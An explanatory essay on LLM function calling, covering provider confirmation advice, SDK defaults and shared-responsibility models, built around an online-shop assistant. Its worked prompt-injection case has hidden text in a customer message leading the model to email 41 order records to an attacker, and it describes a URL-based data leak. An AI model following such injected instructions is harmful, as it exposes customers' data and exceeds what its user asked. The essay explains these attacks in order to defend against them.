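# Function calling and who is responsible for the safety of a language model's actions

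## What is function calling, and who carries out the action?

Function calling, or tool use, lets a language model request actions from other software. On its own, a language model only produces text. It can write an email but cannot send it, and it has no access to a shop's orders unless somebody pastes them into its input. With function calling, a developer supplies a list of functions along with the user's request, and the model can output a tool call, which is a structured request to run one of those functions with given arguments. Another program must then receive the call and run the function.

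Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. OpenAI added function calling to its API on 13 June 2023. Anthropic and Google followed, and all three now document nearly the same procedure for using it.

### From prompts to training

Developers were already connecting models to tools by then, but they had to do it with prompts. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave a large Google model a few worked examples that cycled through a line of reasoning, an action written as text (such as `search[entity]` to look something up on Wikipedia) and the observation that came back. The model then continued the pattern. With only one or two examples, it beat specially trained systems by 34 percentage points in a text-based game, but in question answering it sometimes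 got stuck repeating the same thought and action.

In March 2023 the programmer Simon Willison, in *A simple Python implementation of the ReAct pattern for LLMs*, rebuilt this loop in a few dozen lines of code. His prompt instructed the model to write a line starting with "Action:" and then pause. His program searched for that line with a regular expression (a text-search pattern), ran the matching function, and fed the result back to the model. If the model worded the line a little differently, the search found nothing and the loop ended. Much depended on the developer's code. Willison's calculator function, for instance, passed the model's text straight to Python's `eval`, which runs any expression it receives, harmless or not.

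The June release replaced the improvised prompt with training. According to *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), OpenAI had fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, or trained them further, to detect when a request needs a function and to respond with JSON, a plain-text format for labelled values, that fits the function's description. For example, the model would respond to a request to email Anya about coffee next Friday with a call to `send_email` that includes a recipient and a body. OpenAI also advised developers to use trusted tools and to have users confirm consequential actions. Willison (2023) wrote the same day that the feature was effectively an implementation of ReAct with models fine-tuned for it.

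Function calling made the existing loop more reliable, which made a practical difference. *OpenAI introduces function calling for GPT-4*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that earlier attempts to have GPT-4 pursue goals by itself had often failed for basic reasons, such as the model trying to use tools it did not have.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an online shop builds a customer-service assistant on a provider's API, and a clerk uses it to work through the inbox. The shop supplies four functions:

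- `read_message` fetches a customer's message.
- `lookup_order` returns the record of an order.
- `issue_refund` sends money back to the customer's card.
- `send_email` sends an email from the shop's address.

The shop describes each function to the model with a schema, a formal statement of which arguments the function takes and of what type. For refunds the schema could look like this, in the format that OpenAI uses:

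```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund all or part of an order to the customer's card.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string", "description": "e.g. A-1042"},
      "amount": {"type": "number", "description": "Amount in pounds"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"],
    "additionalProperties": false
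  },
  "strict": true
}
```

The provider inserts these definitions into the text that the model processes. The function's code stays with the shop. The model's only information about the function is the schema and whatever result the application later sends back.

Now the clerk types "please deal with message 311". The application sends that sentence to the provider together with the four schemas, and the model responds with a tool call: `read_message`, with 311 as the argument. The application runs its own `read_message` code and gets the text, in which a customer reports that one of the two mugs in order A-1042 arrived broken and asks for the money back. It then sends a second request, containing the whole conversation so far plus this result. The model responds with a call to `lookup_order`. The application queries the shop's database and returns the record: two mugs, £18.50 each, delivered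 on Tuesday. The response to the third request is the call that would move money:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_7f3",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": "{\"order_id\": \"A-1042\", \"amount\": 18.50}"
}
```

One response can contain several calls, so the application uses the `call_id` to match each result to its call. The application extracts the arguments, runs the refund through the shop's payment system and reports success. The model responds to the fourth request with a call to `send_email` containing an apology to the customer. After the fifth, it returns ordinary text describing what happened for the clerk. This response contains no tool call, so the loop stops.

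Anthropic's *How tool use works* summarizes this as a short program loop. As long as the model's response gives "tool_use" as the reason for stopping, the program runs the tools and sends the conversation back. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* describes the same loop in four steps and marks the step in which the function runs as "your responsibility".

Function calling doesn't fix the number of rounds or the order of the calls. People in the field usually call a system an agent when the model picks each next step itself. Agents can work for a long time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had passed 45 minutes by early January 2026.

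### Whose computer runs the tool

In the mug refund, the shop's own software did all the work outside the model. Other tools run elsewhere, and Anthropic sorts tools into three categories by where they run.

User-defined tools, such as the shop's four functions, are by far the most common. The developer writes the schema, runs the code and returns the result. For Anthropic-schema tools, Anthropic publishes the schema for a common operation, such as running shell commands, editing files or controlling a browser, but the developer's application still executes it. Anthropic has optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with these exact schemas, which gives the company considerable influence over how Claude uses tools that run on somebody else's machine. Both categories are client-executed, meaning that the developer's application runs them.

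The remaining category is server-executed tools, which the developer enables in the request and Anthropic's servers run. These tools are web search, web page fetching, running code in a sandbox and searching for further tools. If the shop enabled web search so that the assistant could check for courier delays, the model's search requests would not pass through any of the shop's code. A single request from the shop might lead to several searches, with the model reading the results of each before starting the next, and the shop's software would usually receive no information about them until they had finished.

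An application can also connect to tools that third parties run on their own servers, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created. In *Function calling using LLMs*, Prakash (2025) built a shopping agent with three hard-coded functions and compared it with an MCP version that could query a server for available tools at runtime. The fixed list makes the agent less adaptable but, in Prakash's view, easier to secure against malicious use. That seems right, since a developer can hardly vet a tool that the application discovers only while it is running.

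### The parties

Four parties have a stake in what the assistant does. The *model provider* trains the model and sells access to it. The *application developer* builds the product and supplies the functions; here that is the shop. The *user* is the clerk. And there is the *affected third party*, someone outside the conversation who bears the consequences, such as a customer whose home address ends up in the wrong inbox. (If the shop put the assistant on its website as a chatbot, the customer typing into it would be the user, and other customers could still be third parties.)

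Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails around it, the tools, and the environment of files and systems the agent can reach. The provider makes the model, and in our example the shop chooses nearly everything else. Anthropic warns that a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool can leave even a well-trained model open to exploitation. One company can also be both the provider and the developer of the application, as Anthropic is with Claude Code.

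### When the message contains instructions

Suppose an attacker sends message 311. It contains a complaint about a late parcel and, below that in white text on a white background, an instruction to look up orders A-1000 to A-1040 and email the records to a given address before replying. The clerk can't see the instruction, but `read_message` returns it with the rest of the text. A model that follows it will output 41 calls to `lookup_order` and one to `send_email`. If the application runs them all, it will email the details of up to 41 orders to the attacker.

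This is a prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in data that a model reads and may follow as if they came from its user or developer. It resembles SQL injection, an attack on databases in which someone enters a command into, say, a web form. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection because a database can treat whatever arrives through the form as data and never as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that language models may never have such a reliable defence because of how they work. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, which includes the shop's instructions, the clerk's request and the stranger's message. Training can make a model more likely to ignore commands in the wrong place,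 but it does not create a boundary that the system enforces.

Tools make a chatbot dangerous. Without them, it can at worst produce bad text. Once the model's output triggers functions, David C advises assuming the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those functions. For the shop, that means assuming a stranger can issue refunds and use the company's email account.

### Mistakes, hijackings and bad requests

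A tool call can also do harm without an attacker, because the model may make a mistake, such as proposing a refund of £185 for an £18.50 mug. In the early days, the format of calls was unreliable too. A developer's forum post, *Don't trust the output for functions*, quoted a warning in OpenAI's code library that the model might return invalid JSON or make up parameters. OpenAI now has a strict mode, set in the last line of the schema above, which makes calls follow the schema. But a schema of this sort constrains only the form of a call, so it would accept the £185 refund because the amount is a number.

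OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports how often one early agent made such mistakes. Operator used a web browser by looking at the screen and clicking, rather than by calling a developer's functions, but agents that call functions can make similar errors. OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse. The other five were not, or could have been serious, and they included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. The sample is small and the model is nearly two years old, so the error rate is weak evidence about current systems.

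A mistaken call of this kind starts with the model. The bulk email of order records is a *hijacked* call, which starts with an outsider and serves that person's aims instead of the clerk's. In a *harmful request*, the model correctly carries out a user's harmful instructions. For example, the clerk might have the assistant refund a friend's orders one by one, or write to customers posing as their bank. OpenAI drew the same distinctions for Operator, considering whether the user, the model or the website might be "misaligned".

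A safeguard against one of these problems may do nothing about another. A clerk who checks each refund has a fair chance of noticing that £185 is wrong. A hijacked call is harder to spot if the email looks routine, and if the clerk is the one stealing, their approval offers no protection.

### The checkpoint outside the model

The provider sees the tool calls that its model produces, but it often cannot see what happens to them afterward. In its 2026 study, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API and had Claude classify them. About 0.8% of them, or roughly 8,000 calls, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic could not determine whether the financial trades that Claude ordered were executed, and an agent that seemed to run unsupervised might have had a human reviewer at a later step.

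For a client-executed tool, the application developer controls whether a call is carried out. The model only proposes the call, whether it is sound, mistaken, hijacked or malicious, and nothing happens until the developer's own program runs the function. That program can reject any refund above the price of the order, hold an email until the clerk has approved it, or execute every call it receives. Microsoft presented this control as an advantage when it brought the June 2023 models to its Azure cloud service, telling developers that it was up to them to execute the calls, "ensuring you remain in control". *OpenAI introduces function calling for GPT-4* objected that developers could now connect whatever tools they liked, with no oversight of whether they used them safely.

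## What do OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tell developers, and what do their defaults do?

OpenAI gave developers safety advice on the day it introduced function calling, and Anthropic and Google have since published their own. A developer who copies a sample from the documentation unchanged gets the provider's default settings, even where the same page advises something else.

### OpenAI's advice in 2023

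OpenAI's June 2023 announcement included one paragraph on safety. The company wrote that it had learned much about combining tools and language models since first releasing ChatGPT plugins, which let ChatGPT call outside services, but that research questions remained open. As an example, it cited a proof-of-concept exploit in which instructions in untrusted data from a tool's output could make the model take unintended actions. This is prompt injection, though Willison pointed out the same day that OpenAI did not use the term.

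OpenAI added that it was working on mitigations. It said developers can protect their applications by taking information only from trusted tools and by asking the user to confirm any action that affects the outside world, such as sending an email, posting online or making a purchase. By writing "can", OpenAI offered these steps as an option, not a condition of using the feature.

The advice about trusted tools is hard to apply to the online shop described earlier, because the shop wrote `read_message` but strangers write the messages it returns. If a tool counts as trusted only when everything it returns is trustworthy, an assistant that works through customers' messages can't use its main tool. If any tool the developer wrote counts as trusted, the advice doesn't protect the shop from the message with hidden instructions. Either way, the shop has to rely on confirmation.

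OpenAI also called the tool's output untrusted but did not extend the warning to the model's output, which the application executes. Once a customer's message can steer the model, the arguments of the next call may come from the customer. A developer who screens incoming messages and then runs every resulting call has left the model's output unchecked. One of the announcement's examples was `sql_query(query: string)`, a function whose single argument is a database command written by the model. OpenAI suggested it for questions such as how many orders a company placed last month, and gave no advice on restricting what the command could do.

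### Google's advice on calls with consequences

Anthropic opened its version of function calling to developers about ten months after OpenAI. Its documentation page *Tool use (function calling)* (April 2024) announced a public beta and told developers to add a header dated 4 April to their requests. The Decoder's *Anthropic makes its Claude 3 family more versatile through tool use* (2024) reported general availability on 31 May. By then developers could use the feature through Anthropic's API and the cloud services of Amazon and Google.

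Of the three companies' main guides to function calling, Google's guide for the Gemini API has the most direct advice on confirmation. As of June 2026, Google told developers to validate a call with the user before executing it if the call has significant consequences, such as placing an order. The advice is one item in a long list of best practices. Google Cloud's *Introduction to function calling* contains the same advice, with updating a database as the example.

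Google's wording is better than OpenAI's in one respect, because it is a plain imperative, but the developer must still judge which consequences are significant. An order clearly qualifies, and an £18.50 refund probably does too for the shop. An email of apology is harder to classify. Most such emails are harmless, but an attacker would need `send_email` to get the customer records out.

Google Cloud also gives an example of a good function description that a developer could mistake for a safeguard. It suggests describing `book_flight_ticket` as a function that books tickets after confirming the user's requirements, such as the time, destination and party size. A model that reads this description will usually ask the user first. But the description is only text in the model's input, and the application will still receive a call if the model skips the question or an injected instruction overrides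 it. If the application's own code holds the call until the user approves, the model can't bypass that approval. Google offers the description as a way to get better results and doesn't claim that it provides security.

### Anthropic's tool-use contract

Anthropic describes tool use as "a contract between your application and the model". The developer specifies which operations are available and what their inputs and outputs look like, and Claude determines when and how to call them. "Contract" is used here in the programming sense of an agreement about what passes through an interface, and it doesn't cover who pays for damage. Anthropic adds that what the application is responsible for depends on where the tool runs.

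Anthropic tells engineers that they can integrate tool use like any other typed interface, except that the caller is a language model that chooses a function based on the conversation. This difference matters a great deal for safety. Ordinary software calls a payment function under conditions that a programmer wrote down and can look up, but Claude might call the same function because a customer told it to. The interface defines the form of the call, but it doesn't establish whether someone entitled to request a refund has requested one.

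Anthropic's page on this contract has no advice about confirmation, and neither do two practical guides that go with it. *Handle tool calls* goes straight from reading the call to running the function. The best practices in *Define tools*, such as describing each tool in at least three or four sentences, are about performance.

One of those performance tips can make approval harder. Anthropic recommends combining related operations into a single tool with an `action` parameter, so that the model has fewer similar tools to choose from. Its example is `create_pr`, `review_pr` and `merge_pr`, which create, review and merge a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). Merging a change is much riskier than reviewing one, but once both use the same tool, an application that decides by tool name which calls need a person's approval can't let reviews through and stop merges unless it also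 checks the arguments.

Anthropic does recommend confirmation in its documentation for computer use, which lets Claude operate a desktop through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Computer use* asked developers to consider four precautions:

- running Claude in a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges
- keeping sensitive data such as login details away from it
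- limiting its internet access to a list of approved domains
- asking a human to confirm decisions with meaningful real-world consequences, along with tasks that require affirmative consent.

The May 2026 version, Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, had nearly the same wording, including "consider".

By October 2026, Anthropic had added an instruction that developers whose applications ask a human to confirm consequential actions should check before each action runs. Claude can now return several desktop actions in one response, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, so a single response may complete a whole multistep operation. Ordinary function calls raise a similar problem because one response can contain several of them. An application that asked the clerk once per response might combine a refund and an email into one question.

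In the same documentation, Anthropic tells developers, this time without the word "consider", to inform end users of the risks and get their consent before enabling computer use in a product. It says the extra care is needed because computer use has different risks from standard API features. This is partly right, since a desktop exposes whatever is on it, whereas a developer picks functions one at a time. But the reason for confirming a consequential decision applies equally to a function that sends money.

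The advice closest to the shop's situation is in *Tool Use Concepts*, a guide to Claude's API that a third party distributes online. It appears to be a copy of a file from Anthropic's `claude-api` skill, a set of instructions that Claude loads when they are relevant to its task. Anthropic includes this skill with Claude Code. For functions that send emails, change databases or move money, the guide advises developers to validate the inputs inside the function and to "consider requiring confirmation for destructive operations". It also advises them to always validate tool inputs before execution. The model writes these inputs, so this advice covers the model's output, which OpenAI left out in 2023.

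If the file is Anthropic's, its main reader is Claude, when it is writing code for somebody. The developer might get a safer program without seeing the advice, or a program in which Claude considered a confirmation step and left it out. The wording is also narrow, because emailing 41 customers' records to a stranger doesn't destroy anything. A literal reader would validate the email address but might not ask for confirmation.

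### OpenAI's guides in 2026

OpenAI's main guide to function calling, as it stood in September 2026, lists issuing refunds among the things a tool can do. One of its code samples runs `send_email` as soon as the model calls it, using the recipient and body the model supplied. Neither the instructions for handling calls nor the list of best practices mentions asking the user first.

OpenAI says in this guide that when the model calls a function, "you must execute it and return the result." In context, the company is explaining that the model can't run the function itself, not ordering developers to carry out every call. The application can return any text as the result, including an error, so the shop could answer a call for a £185 refund with a message that the amount exceeds the order. A beginner could still read the sentence as an instruction to run every call.

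Some of OpenAI's tips on accuracy would also improve safety. For example, OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. If the user has already selected an order from a menu, the refund function should have no `order_id` parameter, and the application's code should supply the number. A hijacked model could then still trigger the refund at the wrong moment, but it could not redirect the money to a different order. The shop's assistant can use this design only in part, because it has to find the order number in the customer's message. But once the assistant has looked up the order, the shop's code could lock the order number and the maximum refund for the rest of the task.

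OpenAI keeps the 2023 advice on confirmation in its guide to MCP, the protocol for third-party tools. In the December 2026 version, it tells developers to "always require approval for sensitive actions", its firmest wording on the subject. It also tells them to connect only to servers they trust, and to prefer a server hosted by the service itself over one that relays requests to it. OpenAI has not verified these servers, and it warns that a malicious one can steal sensitive data from the model's context.

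The guide also describes an attack in which the model leaks data without changing anything. A web page instructs the model to look up a customer in the company's records and put the customer's email address in a URL. When the model fetches that URL, the request delivers the email address to whoever runs the site. A rule that requires approval only before the model writes or sends something could miss this, because both steps look like reading. OpenAI suggests splitting the work into two requests, the first with web search but no access to customer records, and the second with access to the records but no web search. The developer passes along only the facts that the second request needs.

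OpenAI still advises approval, but in a guide about connecting to other companies' servers. A developer who writes only their own functions has less reason to open that guide, and OpenAI's 2023 paragraph would have covered two of the shop's four functions.

### What happens if the developer changes nothing

An ordinary function call has no approval setting. A developer who writes the loop by hand has to write the line that executes the function, and could put a check just before it. Many providers' libraries, called software development kits (SDKs), already include that line.

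Google's Python SDK does this by default. A developer can pass it ordinary Python functions, and the SDK generates the schemas, runs each function that the model calls, sends back the results and repeats until the model returns text. For the shop, the configuration could look like this:

```python
config = types.GenerateContentConfig(
    tools=[read_message, lookup_order, issue_refund, send_email],
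    # The SDK runs the functions itself unless the developer adds:
    # automatic_function_calling=types.AutomaticFunctionCallingConfig(
    #     disable=True
    # ),
)
```

The shop's main program receives only the final text, after the refund and the email have gone out. In one of Google's examples, the model checks the temperature in London and the SDK then sets a thermostat without pausing.

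Google's SDKs for Python and JavaScript can treat MCP tools in the same way. They run the tool on the third party's server, return the result to the model and continue until there are no more calls. Google calls this support experimental, and its Python sample includes commented-out lines that would turn the behaviour off. On the same page, Google advises developers to validate consequential calls with the user. A developer can follow this advice by disabling automatic calling or by putting the confirmation step inside `issue_refund`. The second option is awkward for an MCP tool because its code belongs to somebody else.

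Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* documents a similar loop, still in beta, which runs tools when Claude calls them. Anthropic tells developers who need human approval to write the loop by hand instead. It says this openly, in the second sentence of the page, but developers who want the safeguard have to give up the convenient option.

There is a case for these defaults. Most calls in a typical application are lookups, and a program that asked for approval before each one would be close to useless. A library also can't determine from a schema that `issue_refund` moves money and `lookup_order` doesn't. But the developer knows, and a library could require the developer to state it for each function before running anything. Code that runs on the developer's machine can also ask for approval by default, as another Anthropic library, the Agent SDK, does. When Claude requests a tool that the permission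 rules haven't already approved, the SDK calls a function in which the developer can prompt the user to allow or deny it.

AI SDK, a third-party toolkit, has made the same choice as Google. According to its documentation, *Tool Approvals*, tools that come with code to execute run automatically by default. Developers can require approval for selected tools, and AI SDK suggests doing so for those that spend money, send messages or modify data, among others.

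### Approval for other people's tools

OpenAI does require approval by default for tools on MCP servers. Suppose the shop connects to a courier's server with two tools, `track_parcel` and `redirect_parcel`. When the model calls either one, the API pauses and returns an approval request with the tool's name and arguments. The shop's application then approves or rejects that one call in a new request. The developer can skip approval for `track_parcel` alone, or for the whole server by setting `require_approval` to "never". OpenAI describes skipping approval as a way to get faster responses once the developer trusts the server.

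The first sample in OpenAI's guide sets `require_approval` to "never". OpenAI explains that the sample connects to a public server with read-only tools for searching OpenAI's own documentation, and says developers should use approvals when sharing sensitive data. The exception is sensible, since searching public documentation exposes very little. But a later sample that reads a user's Google Calendar has the same setting without the explanation. Calendars are private, and outsiders can often put text into them by sending an invitation. An injected instruction could achieve little in this sample because the calendar is the only tool. If a developer copied the sample and added a way to send email, an injected instruction could cause the model to send private calendar details to an attacker.

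OpenAI sends the approval request to the developer's software, which might show a person an approval button or approve every request automatically. OpenAI can't tell from the exchange which happened. The default therefore guarantees that the program pauses, but a person makes the decision only if the developer builds the software that way.

Anthropic's *Permission policies* covers Managed Agents, a beta service in which Anthropic runs the agent's loop on its own servers. By default, Anthropic's built-in tools, including one that runs shell commands, execute without confirmation, but tools from MCP servers wait for approval so that a tool added to a server later can't run unnoticed. Developers can override either default, for example by requiring approval for shell commands only. They can also choose `auto`, which isn't the default for any set of tools. Under this setting, Anthropic's server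 evaluates each call and may block it.

These policies do not cover functions that run in the developer's own application. Anthropic leaves the application to control whether they run. If the shop moved its assistant to Managed Agents, a request to track a parcel through the courier's server would wait for approval by default, but a call to `issue_refund` would reach the shop's code with no approval setting.

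OpenAI can go further in ChatGPT, where it controls the user interface as well as the API. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* describes a feature, which the company calls "powerful but dangerous", for connecting ChatGPT to MCP servers. By default, the user must confirm any action that writes data, and can inspect the full arguments first. ChatGPT treats a tool as read-only if it has the `readOnlyHint` label and assumes that any unlabelled tool can write, so forgetting the label leads to more confirmation requests. The user can have ChatGPT remember an approval for the rest of a conversation, but must approve the action again in a new one.

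The read-only label comes with the tool, so a dishonest operator could put it on a tool that deletes files. Tools that only read can also leak data, as OpenAI's example of the customer's email address shows.

### Advice and defaults compared

The table compares the main documents. The companies revise these pages often, so the dates are those of the versions described here.

| Provider | Document and date | Advice on confirmation | Strength | Default |
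|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | API announcement, June 2023 | Add user confirmation before actions with real-world impact | "can" | No built-in approval |
| OpenAI | Function-calling guide, September 2026 | None in its instructions for handling calls or its best practices | None | No built-in approval |
| OpenAI | MCP guide, December 2026 | Require approval for sensitive actions | "always" | Asks the developer's application before each call |
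| OpenAI | ChatGPT developer mode, June 2026 | Review the input to write actions carefully | Imperative | Asks the person before write actions |
| Google | Gemini API guide, June 2026 | Validate calls with significant consequences with the user | Imperative | Python SDK runs functions passed to it; Python and JavaScript SDKs run MCP tools |
| Google Cloud | Function-calling guide, September 2026 | Validate orders, database updates and other significant calls with the user | Imperative | The application executes the call |
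| Anthropic | *How tool use works*, November 2026 | None | None | No built-in approval |
| Anthropic | Tool runner, November 2026 | Write the loop by hand if human approval is needed | Conditional | Runs tools automatically |
| Anthropic | Computer use, May 2026 | Ask a human to confirm consequential decisions | "consider" | The application runs each action |
| Anthropic | Managed Agents, November 2026 | Require approval for tools that an end user should not run without review | Imperative | Built-in tools run; MCP tools wait |

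In this advice, none of the providers tells developers that they "must" obtain confirmation. The providers' terms of service could impose duties that the documentation doesn't.

When OpenAI and Anthropic ask for approval by default, they mostly do so for third-party tools. This is a sensible defense against a malicious server, but it does little against the attack OpenAI described in 2023, in which harmful text arrives through a tool that works as intended. In the shop example, the attacker's message comes in through `read_message`, the records come in through `lookup_order`, and both leave through `send_email`. None of the approval defaults for MCP tools would interrupt this theft, because all three functions belong to the shop.

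Anthropic has one default protection against prompt injection, though only for certain tools. When a developer enables computer use, classifiers scan what the tools return, including screenshots, for injected instructions. If they flag something, they steer Claude to check whether the instruction came from the developer or user. Developers must contact Anthropic's support team to turn this protection off, whereas they can turn off OpenAI's MCP approvals themselves by setting them to "never".

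## What does shared responsibility need in order to make anyone safer?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly leave the application developer to decide which calls run. The technology industry calls this kind of division between a supplier and its customer "shared responsibility". The phrase comes from cloud computing, where businesses rent computers and storage from companies such as Amazon.

### The cloud version

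Amazon's *Shared Responsibility Model* divides responsibility for security between its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and its customers. AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, hardware, networks and software that run its services. Customers are responsible for security "in" the cloud, meaning whatever they store or build there.

The division of responsibility depends on the service. A customer that rents a virtual machine on Amazon EC2 must update the operating system, maintain any software it installs and configure the firewall. With Amazon S3, a storage service, AWS runs the operating system and the platform too, but the customer must still manage its data, including how it is encrypted and who can read it. Some duties, such as patching, fall on both parties but cover different parts of the system. AWS patches its infrastructure, and the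 EC2 customer patches its own operating system.

Microsoft has adapted the shared responsibility model to AI by dividing an AI product into three layers: the platform that runs the AI model, the application that calls it, and the way people use the application. In general, whoever performs the tasks in a layer also has to secure it. For finished products such as Copilot, Microsoft accepts operational responsibility for everything from the AI model to the plugins. A company that builds its own application on Microsoft's platform gets built-in filters for harmful inputs and outputs, but it must secure the application itself. The online shop would be in this position and would have to secure all four of its functions.

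Microsoft advises customers to start with finished products, because this minimises the responsibility and expertise they need. The advice helps Microsoft sell those products, but it is also sound, since many customers neglect their part. The evidence on how many is rough. SecurityBrief UK reported a Microsoft survey in which about half of organisations lacked security controls specific to generative AI. The survey measured missing controls rather than accidents, but shared responsibility can't work well if half the customers haven't started on their part.

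Cloud suppliers have responded in part with safer defaults. Businesses kept exposing private files on S3, Amazon's storage service, by getting the permissions wrong. Since April 2023, Amazon has blocked public access to every new S3 bucket, or file container, unless the customer removes the block. The customer is still responsible for permissions, but a single wrong setting no longer makes the files public. Ordinary function calls have no equivalent block.

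### Where the analogy breaks down

The cloud model suits function calling in one important way: the customer knows things the supplier doesn't. AWS can't tell which files a business means to publish, and the model provider can't tell what the shop charges for a mug or how much the clerk may refund. The shop can also enforce a refund limit in its own code, whatever input the model has received.

The analogy is much weaker for the model itself. If the shop stores customer records on S3 and denies strangers access, S3 refuses their requests however they word them. A model has no such setting, so it might ignore the white text in message 311 and then follow the same instruction in different words next week. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper that OpenAI published in December 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged that, with few exceptions, a model developer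 can't guarantee to its customers how a model will behave.

This makes it harder to tell which party is responsible for a failure. When files leak from S3, either the customer's settings allowed it or AWS's software failed to enforce them, and an investigator can usually find out which. When the shop's assistant emails 41 order records to a stranger, the model followed an instruction it should have ignored, and the shop's program ran the calls. Either party could have prevented the leak. But the shop can't patch the model the way an EC2 customer patches an operating system, and the provider can't add a check to `send_email`.

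The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, has tried to divide such failures layer by layer. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), whose reviewers included staff of Google, Amazon and Anthropic, has an example in which a prompt injection gets personal data out of a customer-service chatbot. CoSAI holds four parties accountable:

- the model provider, for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting its known weaknesses
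- the cloud platform, for protections such as isolating customers' systems from one another
- the application developer, for checking inputs and for controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data
- the organisation that deployed the chatbot, for deciding which data it could reach and for having a plan to respond to incidents.

The shop is both the application developer and the deploying organisation, so it would have two of these sets of duties. CoSAI's division is better than one that only splits duties between supplier and customer, because several controls can fail in one incident. According to CoSAI, AWS had not yet published an AI version of its own shared responsibility model.

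### How OpenAI divided the duties in 2023

Shavit and colleagues distinguish a *model developer*, who trains the model, a *system deployer*, who builds and runs the system around it, and a *user*, who gives it a task. In the shop's case, these are the model provider, the shop and the clerk.

In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. It buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead, and the user notices too late for a refund. The model developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have blocked purchases without explicit approval, and the user could have declined to let an unreliable system spend money. Even the airline could have required a human's consent. Each of them can therefore blame the others.

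The proposed practices mostly follow from these roles. Model developers could give the model cautious defaults, such as assuming that users would rather not spend money. Deployers should give users enough context to understand what they are approving and show them a record of the agent's actions. Either the deployer or the user should assess whether the system is reliable enough for the task, but if each expects the other to do it, it is unclear who will.

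Shavit and colleagues point out that the deployer may often know more about a particular use than the model developer or even the user. This supports letting the shop set the rules for refunds. But they say in a footnote that they don't intend the three roles as a formula for allocating responsibility, which may depend on context. For example, more responsibility may fall on the doctor when a hospital uses an agent to make diagnoses, and more on the company when it sells a similar agent to consumers as a personal diagnostic tool.

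They also apply the roles to OpenAI itself. In their example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI is the model developer, but it also runs the infrastructure that connects the model to tools such as code execution, so they conclude that it shares the deployer's role with the application developer. By the same reasoning, a provider that runs web search on its own servers is partly a deployer of the shop's assistant.

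The biggest gap for the shop is that none of the proposed practices covers how to stop attackers from hijacking an agent. Shavit and colleagues acknowledged this and expected the problem to need new practices.

### The case for leaving it to the developer

Shavit and colleagues want accountability to reduce harm as efficiently as possible, and they cite William Landes and Richard Posner's economic analysis of accident law. A central idea in this field is that the law should place the cost of an accident on the *cheapest cost avoider*, legal scholar Guido Calabresi's term for whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that is worth its price. A precaution that costs B and lowers the probability of a loss L by P is worth taking when B < P × L.

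The shop is clearly the cheapest avoider for the £185 refund. Suppose a price check would remove a 20% yearly chance of losing £1,000 to mistaken refunds. The check is then worth up to £200 a year, and a programmer at the shop could write it in an hour. To add the same check, the provider would first need access to the shop's order database.

For prompt injection the answer may be different. Suppose 10,000 businesses would each have to spend £2,000 on filters, or £20 million in total, while the provider could achieve the same protection with £5 million of training. The provider is then the cheaper avoider, even though each business controls whether its own calls run. It is often cheapest for both to act, because training reduces the number of hijacked calls and a limit on `send_email` reduces the damage from the rest. The argument therefore supports assigning each precaution to the party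 best placed to take it, rather than making the developer responsible for everything that happens after a call.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, makes a broader case based on control instead of cost. The paper uses Promise Theory, which models systems whose parts make their own decisions. Under its "Downstream Principle", whoever receives something chooses whether to use it. Burgess therefore treats the model's reply as an offer and holds the owner of the software that accepts it and activates the tools responsible, however inappropriate the reply was.

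This accurately describes how function calling works, but it goes too far as a rule for assigning blame. By the same logic, responsibility passes further down to the clerk, and Burgess does give the end user final responsibility for using the service at all. But someone who can refuse a call may not be able to recognise a bad one. Burgess also allows that negligence by whoever made the offer could shift the balance of blame.

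### The case against

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology. Shavit and colleagues cite Elish when they warn that people may hold a party responsible for an outcome it could not reasonably have prevented.

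The clerk could easily end up in this position. If the shop's software displays only the first line of an email for the clerk to approve, the log will still show that the clerk approved the whole message. A small shop could be in a similar position relative to the provider, because it has the last technical chance to stop a call but didn't train the model and can't inspect it.

Elish's concept concerns a person close to the accident, while Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, look at the whole chain of organisations that produce an outcome together, linked by flows of data. Responsibility is spread among these organisations, and each can see only part of the chain. Cobbe, Veale and Singh call this limit the "accountability horizon". The shop can't see how the provider trained the model, and the provider can't see what `send_email`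 does after a call. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, concluded from the paper that there is often no single entity one can legitimately hold accountable.

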